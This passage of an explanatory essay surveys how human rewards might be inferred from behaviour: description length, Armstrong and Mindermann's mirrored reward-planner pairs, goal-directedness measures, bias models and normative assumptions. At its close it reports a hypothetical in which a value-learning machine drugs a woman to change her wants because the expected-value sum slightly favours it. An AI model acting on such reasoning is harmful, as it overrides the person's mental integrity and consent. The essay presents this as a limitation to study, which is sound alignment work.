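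The first term is *descriptiveness*, or how well h predicts each fact on its own. The second is *co-explanation*, or how much better h predicts the facts together than one by one. T(h) covers qualities we can judge without the facts, such as simplicity, and C(h) covers background knowledge about which explanations are plausible in the context. If T(h) measures only brevity and context makes no difference, the explanation with the highest total has the shortest two-part code.

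*Power* and *unification* are the average descriptiveness and co-explanation expected if h is true, so we can work them out before seeing any facts. Suppose a woman skips the gym and overspends, and two explanations both give each habit a probability of one half. In the first, the habits are unrelated. In the second, both come from impatience, so the probability that she has both habits is 0.4, as is the probability that she has neither.

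| | Unrelated habits | Impatience |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Co-explanation | 0 bits | 0.68 bits |
| Power | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Unification | 0 bits | 0.28 bits |

If the second explanation is true, each additional person we observe adds 0.28 bits in its favour on average. If it takes 50 bits more to state than the first, we would need to observe about 180 people before it had the shorter total.

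A theory can also unify many facts without being simple. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theories often connect many facts, but only through an elaborate web of hidden causes. Someone might claim that the woman skips the gym, overspends and files her taxes late to spite her mother. This theory connects all her failings, but it needs a separate story about how each one hurts her mother.

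People do not always prefer the more unified explanation. In one experiment that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants considered why Lois had painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on her antique rug over the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, although the second would also predict many other things about her. This preference may be sensible, since in the ten-task example, too, a general bias was worth its extra length only when it helped explain several tasks.

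The framework does not show which compatible pair is right. Any pair that predicts every choice with certainty has the maximum descriptiveness, which is zero. Its co-explanation is also zero, because knowing some choices cannot make the others more predictable. Only simplicity and context are left to separate such pairs, but simplicity does not reliably favour the sensible one, and using context requires assumptions about people.

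Wojtowicz and DeDeo also point out that a model can predict very well and still hardly count as an explanation, even after someone has looked inside it. Critics have raised a similar doubt about Centaur, the language model trained on psychology experiments.

### Simple rules and complicated minds

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that good explanations in psychology may have to be complicated. The title refers to Ptolemy's model of the planets, in which each planet moves on a circle whose centre moves on another circle. Simpler sun-centred models already existed, but Greek astronomers calculated with ruler and compass, and for them circles were the most efficient way to find where a planet would appear. Endress thinks that what people find easy to learn likewise depends on the mental tools they happen to have, and that formal simplicity is a poor guide to it.

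In several of his examples, how easy a task is for people or animals does not match how simple it is on paper:

- People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than that it consists of the same shape twice, although a mirror image requires an extra operation.
- Animals easily learn to associate a taste with sickness or a sound with pain. They find it much harder, or even impossible, to associate a taste with pain or a sound with sickness.
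- Seven-month-old babies who have heard "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the same pattern in "bapopo". Adults fail to learn such patterns when the repeated element is a noun or a verb, although they can learn them with animals and items of clothing.

Endress also discusses a model of how infants might find words in continuous speech by minimising description length. In his simplified version, the description length of "thedogbitesthedog" is the number of words in the vocabulary, plus the number of letters needed to spell them, plus the number of words needed to write out the sequence. Treating every letter as a word gives a total of 35, and treating the whole sequence as one word gives 19. A vocabulary of "thedog" and "bites" gives 16, the lowest of the three.

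The model finds many real word boundaries, but Endress doubts that infants learn this way. The result depends on whether they hear speech as single sounds or as syllables, which the model cannot be used to determine. The model also makes some odd predictions, for example that a learner who heard "dog" over and over, followed by "pig" over and over, should conclude after one minute that "dogdogdog" is a word, and after two minutes that "dogdogdogdog" is. People also have so much long-term memory that they may have little need to save space.

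These are good reasons to doubt that people learn by looking for the shortest description, but much weaker reasons for psychologists to stop comparing theories by total length. A planner with a special rule for tastes and sickness is longer than one that treats all associations alike. But if the rule takes 100 bits and saves half a bit on each trial, the total is shorter after more than 200 trials. Endress's examples suggest that the best planner for a human will contain many such rules.

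He also suggests that people may prefer simple explanations because they are easier to remember. In one experiment, most participants chose a single disease over two separate ones to explain a space alien's two symptoms. If memory explains this preference, an explanation of someone's behaviour that seems simple to us may still be long when written as a program.

### Two programs for Alice

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker game shows what we could learn by looking inside a person instead. Alice has a hand that only one pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. An appendix to the paper gives two short programs that could have produced her call.

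| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | Her cards and the cards on the table | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if that chance is | Above one half | Below one half |
| Otherwise | Folds | Folds |

The programs differ only in how they estimate her chance of winning and in the direction of the comparison. If the two methods of estimation are about equally long, the programs have nearly the same description length. Explanatory power doesn't distinguish them either, since each program guarantees that she calls and so scores 1. Yet the two programs describe her as wanting exactly opposite things.

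We could tell these two programs apart by watching more hands. If Alice had poor cards and Bob was confident, the first program would fold and the second would call. But a real Alice's motives could be harder to infer. *Poker example*, which discusses an earlier version of the game devised by Xavier O'Rourke, suggests that she might want Bob but still have played to win in earlier hands, so he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent at the end. Asking her might not help, because people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction.

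If we looked at the program itself, we could see what she estimated and how she used the estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could reveal her preferences even where her whole policy does not. Their results about absurd pairs do not rule this out, because they concern an observer who knows only her policy.

However, we can read the programs only because Armstrong and Mindermann have labelled the parts. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* considers a program for Alice that produces a low number when Bob looks confident, and then folds. If Alice takes his confidence as a sign of good cards, the number represents her chance of winning, and she folds to save money. If she thinks he is bluffing, the same low number means she expects to win, and she folds in order to lose.

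We could find out what the number represents by looking at how it is connected to the world. Suppose Bob has to show his cards after each hand, and the program then adjusts its estimates to match the results better. If the number also rises when Alice has better cards, it would be reasonable to call it her estimate of her chance of winning.

An estimate's connections to a larger model can matter even when the estimate is bad. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin", but she picks "New York". Her picture of which words Bob associates with each other is wrong, and it gets worse with every round. On this evidence alone, she might be trying to lose. But if this picture is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she meets Bob or thinks about him, it is more natural to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

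Armstrong and Mindermann warn that nobody knows what the brain's equivalents of these variables are. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help, since they show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts.

Even if we knew Alice's estimate with certainty, the mirrored reading would still be possible. If she calls whenever she expects to win, we would naturally conclude that she wants the money. But she could also want to lose and make the same mistake every time she turns her estimate into a choice. To rule this out, we have to assume that people usually act on their beliefs to get what they want.

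## Assumptions that narrow down a person's rewards

An observer who prefers the sensible reading of the gym-goer to its mirror image has to assume something about people that their behaviour cannot show. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

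The assumption has a definite place in the mathematics. To work out how probable a policy π is for someone with reward R, an observer must average over the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

P(p) is the probability an observer gives planner p before seeing any behaviour. Suppose a woman always chooses tea over coffee, and the observer has no idea beforehand which she prefers. There are only two possible planners, one that always picks what she wants and one that always picks what she doesn't want. If the observer thinks both planners equally likely, the odds that she prefers tea stay at one to one. If the observer gives the first planner a probability of 0.9, the odds rise to nine to one after her first choice, and further choices don't change them.

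### Doing well by one's own reward

The most natural assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long used it. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues allowed for imperfect behaviour by looking for a reward under which the observed policy scores higher than most others and as little as possible below the rest.

On its own, this assumption favours the greedy pair, because a person always succeeds at doing whatever she does. A commenter on Armstrong's post therefore suggested that the reward should also be short. Several formal measures combine success and length.

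In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask when it makes sense to explain a system by its goals. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a direct rule from what it senses to what it does, and an *agent* if we describe it by a goal it pursues with some mistakes. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain why its path is a parabola. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

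If both kinds of description are equally probable beforehand, the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour y, is

P(agent | y) = M_g(y) / [M_g(y) + M_d(y)].

M_g(y) is the average probability that the goal-based descriptions give to the behaviour, and M_d(y) is the same average for the mechanical descriptions. In the general version, a description of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ) in its average, so the formula compares code lengths.

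Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. Under the mechanical rules, each move depends on the previous move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. In the goal-based descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons. The table gives the code lengths in bits.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
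| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The third row is encouraging for anyone studying people, because a goal can be the better explanation of even a very inefficient route. The result in the fourth row depends on the extra assumption that agents occasionally switch goals. Without it, the goal-based description takes 132.9 bits and the triangle looks like a device. In the last row, a plain list of the moves would take 200 bits, so neither description helps.

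However, this method has trouble telling the mirrored pair apart. When one of two options serves the goal better, the method's code length is the same as the length of the corrections in the ten-task example, where eight mistakes in 200 choices took 53 bits. But 192 mistakes also take 53 bits, because listing the eight successes takes as many bits as listing eight failures. Someone who nearly always fails to get what she wants therefore fits the method as well as someone who nearly always succeeds.

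MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, have the same problem and point it out themselves. They measure how much better we can predict a decision D in situation S if we assume that it serves a utility function U, which is another name for a reward. For a single choice among n options, their measure in bits is

MEG(π) = max E[log₂ π_β(D | S)] + log₂ n,

where E is the average over what the system really does and the maximum is over β. The model π_β picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. A high β means that the model nearly always picks the best option, zero means that it picks at random, and a very negative β means that it nearly always picks the worst.

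Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Predicting each move takes 0.72 bits on average if we know about the goal and 1 bit if we don't, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 1, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance. This would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming that success is better evidence of a goal than failure.

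A third measure, Vanessa Kosoy's *goal-directed intelligence*, counts the length of the goal and also excludes the mirrored pair. A policy π has an intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

C is the length of a program plus the logarithm of the computing resources it needs, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs are from a simple starting point. Roughly, g is the length of the simplest equally successful policy minus the length of the goal and beliefs that explain it.

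Suppose a shopkeeper wants to make a profit, and the simplest policy that earns as much as hers takes 5,000 bits to describe, her goal takes 500 and her beliefs take 1,500. Then g is 5,000 − 500 − 1,500 = 3,000. If we instead say that she wants to lose money, giving everything away would meet that goal better than her policy does and takes perhaps 50 bits to describe, so g is negative. If we say that she wants to do exactly what she does, her goal takes about as many bits to describe as her policy, so g cannot be much above zero.

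The table compares how the measures treat three absurd rewards for a successful person who chooses between two options at a time.

| Measure | Wants nothing | Wants whatever she does | Wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | No credit | No advantage over a mechanical rule | Same as the sensible reward |
| Prediction from a goal | No credit | Full credit | Same as the sensible reward |
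| The same, but negative below chance | No credit | Full credit | Negative |
| Goal-directed intelligence | No credit | No credit | No credit |

MacDermott and colleagues can avoid the full credit in the second column by considering only certain utility functions, such as those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Kosoy's measure does best here, but the more success an observer demands, the harder it is to recognise wants that people are bad at pursuing. The measure would give the gym-goer little credit for wanting to be fit, because "go to every session" is a very short policy that would make her fitter than she is.

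Kosoy's measure also may not pick out a single goal. One critic objected that two different goals can have the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the aim was to serve an unknown goal well, which does not require identifying it. She conjectured that any two goals that explain a sufficiently intelligent policy lead to nearly equally good behaviour. She thought her first formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, but that a different version might be true.

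### Means mistaken for ends

The commenter who proposed short rewards and effective planners soon found that the idea tends to pick out simple means to many ends, such as maximising entropy (physical disorder), instead of the ends themselves. Cooking, driving and heating a house all increase entropy, and that goal takes much less to describe than a list of what people want from dinner, travel and warmth.

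Kosoy's measure would probably rule out entropy as a person's goal, because setting fire to things is a simple policy that produces far more entropy than a person normally does. Money is harder to rule out, because no simple policy earns as much as a capable person does.

Suppose the goal of making money takes 20 bits to describe and mispredicts 20 of a woman's 200 choices, while her real goals take 300 bits and mispredict five. Including the bits needed to correct the errors, the totals are 118 bits for money and 339 for her real goals, so money gives the shorter description. If the error rates stay the same over 2,000 choices, the totals are 964 and 644, and her real goals give the shorter description.

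More data help in this example because she sometimes gives up money to get the things she wants it for. But she may make those choices only late in life, or never. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* gives the extreme example of two imaginary machines, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples. Both would spend most of their time gathering energy and expanding through space, and would start making different objects only towards the end. The essay proposes measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves such shared intermediate goals. If that is right, evidence that someone is competent may reveal very little about her final goals.

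Looking inside an agent might not separate the two either. The same essay describes an agent that starts in one place and can move left or right, after which it stays there forever. If it stores a single value for each place, the value of the starting place is the higher of the other two. Someone who read these values would not know that the start matters only as a way to reach another place. The essay suggests that a mouse's brain may store something similar, with means and ends mixed together.

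A machine that assumes people are competent can also mistake harm they didn't foresee for something they want. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one participant asked what a machine should conclude if people's actions, for reasons nobody understands, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. If the machine assumed that people do better than chance at getting what they want, it would conclude that they wanted the terrible future.

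### Learning the planner from examples

An observer could avoid describing the planner by learning it from tasks where the reward is already known. In the ten-task example, the biased planner took 400 bits to describe. A yes-or-no choice provides at most one bit, so learning the planner would take at least 400 choices, or two tasks of 200 choices each. The observer could then use the planner to infer the rewards on the other eight tasks.

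An observer can also begin with a nearly rational planner and adjust it until it fits the person's behaviour. The search is then more likely to settle on a sensible planner than on the mirrored one, even if both fit equally well, because the mirrored planner is far from the starting point. But this starting point may mislead the observer about someone who is wrong more often than right. For example, a gambler who loses on nearly every casino visit may look more like a nearly rational man who enjoys losing than a badly mistaken man who hopes to win.

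Rohin Shah and colleagues tried both approaches in 2019 with simulated people in small grid worlds, using a neural network as the planner. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but this benefit was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. They concluded that, for now, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann had called an earlier version of the work a promising first try.

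Both approaches still rely on a normative assumption. A psychologist who pays people for correct answers assumes that they want the money, and that they plan the same way in the experiment as they do when choosing a career. But someone who is careful with a small stake in a laboratory may be careless with a pension.

### A short list of biases

An observer can also consider only a few likely biases, as Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did in their simulations with cafés and doughnut shops. One of these biases was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward r that is d steps away has a present value of

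r / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience.

Suppose a woman with k = 1 values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 18. The doughnut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further along the same street. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the meal 18/6 = 3, so she books a table at the café. But when she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 6, so she buys the doughnut. If she had known this would happen, she could have avoided the shop by taking a route one step longer. When she set out, the meal would then have been worth 18/7, or about 2.6, still more than the doughnut's 2.5.

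An observer who assumes a rational planner would have to treat either the booking or the doughnut as a random slip. If she took the detour instead, the observer might conclude that she disliked the street. Ignoring a person's false beliefs causes similar errors. If a man walks to a closed noodle shop and turns round, an observer may infer that he enjoys the walk, unless the observer considers that he may have thought the shop was open.

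The observer has to get the strength of the bias right, as well as its type. The booking and the doughnut together set limits on how much she can value the meal, but those limits depend on the k the observer assumes.

| Assumed k | The meal is worth more than | The meal is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 14 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 16 | 70 |

The range in the first row is the narrowest, and it excludes the true value of 18. An observer who underestimated her impatience would therefore be wrong and unusually confident, and would choose a treat worth 15 over the café. Repeating the same two choices would not correct the mistake.

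In a mathematical analysis, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even very mild errors in the assumed planner, including its discount rate, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which a wrong model of the reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. A short list of biases makes rewards much easier to infer, but a slight error in the list can make the inferred rewards very wrong.

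Some researchers hope to derive the list from a general principle. If people's biases come from making the best use of limited time and brainpower in their ancestors' conditions, an observer would have fewer planners to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult in practice, and they say its assumption that people want roughly what evolution favoured is certainly false.

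A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested looking for inconsistent trades instead. A woman trades tokens A and E for a B, the B for a C, and the C for an A. She has lost an E and gained nothing. If she then trades the A for ten Es, she evidently does care about Es. An observer could conclude that she overlooks small losses or is too eager to trade. The commenter recognised that this conclusion relies on a strong assumption, since the woman might just enjoy trading.

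### Taking people at their word

One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved the wrong theorem. They require only that a compatible pair yield the person's policy. The participant wanted the pair to fit everything we observe, including remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now". Such remarks separate what a person wants from their mistakes, and they seem to rule out the absurd pairs. Simplicity might then be enough to choose among the rest, at least in familiar situations.

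The participant accepted that the original theorem would apply to a mind picked at random from all possible minds. With an alien from our own universe, we could use what it said about its values and what we know about how it evolved. In physics, we have no similar evidence about how to divide events into laws and initial conditions. Kokotajlo agreed that this was an important difference.

Armstrong replied that a remark is only behaviour, so we need to know whether the person is telling the truth. The indifferent pair already predicts that the gym-goer will say she ought to be exercising. It conflicts with her remark only if we also require the remark to be true. That requirement is a normative assumption, and a fairly good one, since most people who say they want to be healthy probably do.

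The assumption also has to cover what words mean. A defender of the mirrored reading could claim that when the gym-goer says "I want to be fit", "want" means what we would call "dread". All her remarks about her wants would then be true. We would normally reject this translation because other people use the word differently, but they all have mirrored readings too.

People's statements about themselves can also change for trivial reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study in which people answered questions about their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about a pair of gambles where people disagree about which choice is rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer would have to decide whether to trust their answers from before or after the argument.

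Armstrong and Mindermann hope to use the judgements that people share about one another, which suggest that people start from similar normative assumptions. One could also look inside the person, as with the two programs for Alice's poker hand. A commenter on Armstrong's post combined these ideas, suggesting that a machine could start with the ordinary picture of people as having desires, beliefs and limitations, find which part of a person plays the role of desires in that picture, and serve that part. The picture would then be the normative assumption.

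### How many obvious constraints are enough

The longest argument under Armstrong's post was about how much one would have to assume. A commenter gave the example of picking up a knife in his kitchen, where he could make a sandwich or stab himself, and he made a sandwich. A reward that scores stabbing higher must be wrong, and a reward of zero everywhere cannot explain why he chose the sandwich. The commenter thought that a few such tests would remove most of the dangerous rewards.

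Armstrong replied, much as he did to Kokotajlo, that rejecting any particular reward is easy, but adding enough clear examples to exclude all the wrong ones would amount to "hand-crafting" the whole of the right reward. The commenter answered that each test removes many rewards at once, so the proportion of harmful ones should fall quickly.

Both points are correct, and together they suggest how many tests one would need. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the remaining possibilities. If the sensible pair takes 16,000 bits more than the policy, as in the earlier example of a page of instructions, finding it would take up to about 16,000 tests. That is far more than a few, but 320 people could supply them by answering 50 questions each. If the pair took only 50 bits more, the commenter's optimism would be justified.

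In practice, many tests would overlap, so the observer would need more of them. But they do not need to identify the exact planner and reward, because many slightly different rewards would lead a machine to help in the same way. The commenter similarly argued that finding a good reward would be enough even if the planner remained unknown.

When Armstrong asked for explicit constraints, the commenter proposed a score with four parts. The planner and reward should predict what people do, the reward should be higher for actions they take than for actions they avoid, and both the planner and the reward should be simple. The commenter admitted it was unclear how to choose the avoided actions. This is a serious difficulty because, if staying at home counts as an action the gym-goer took and exercising as one she avoided, the second part favours a reward for staying at home. To prevent this, someone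 has to leave out her mistakes in advance.

The commenter also doubted that the remaining uncertainty would matter much, since we never know a person's policy perfectly anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case where even a little uncertainty could matter. Suppose a machine is 95 per cent sure that a woman's wants stay the same whatever it does to her. It gives a 5 per cent chance to the idea that if it drugged her into wanting something else, the new want would count as her own. If it leaves her alone, she gets 60 units of what she wants on either view. If it drugs her, she pursues something very easy and gets 100 units of that, while still getting 58 units by her original wants. The machine's expected total from drugging her is

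0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 58 = 60.1,

which is slightly more than 60. The machine would therefore drug her, although it is nearly certain that this is not what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet include ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would use to object.
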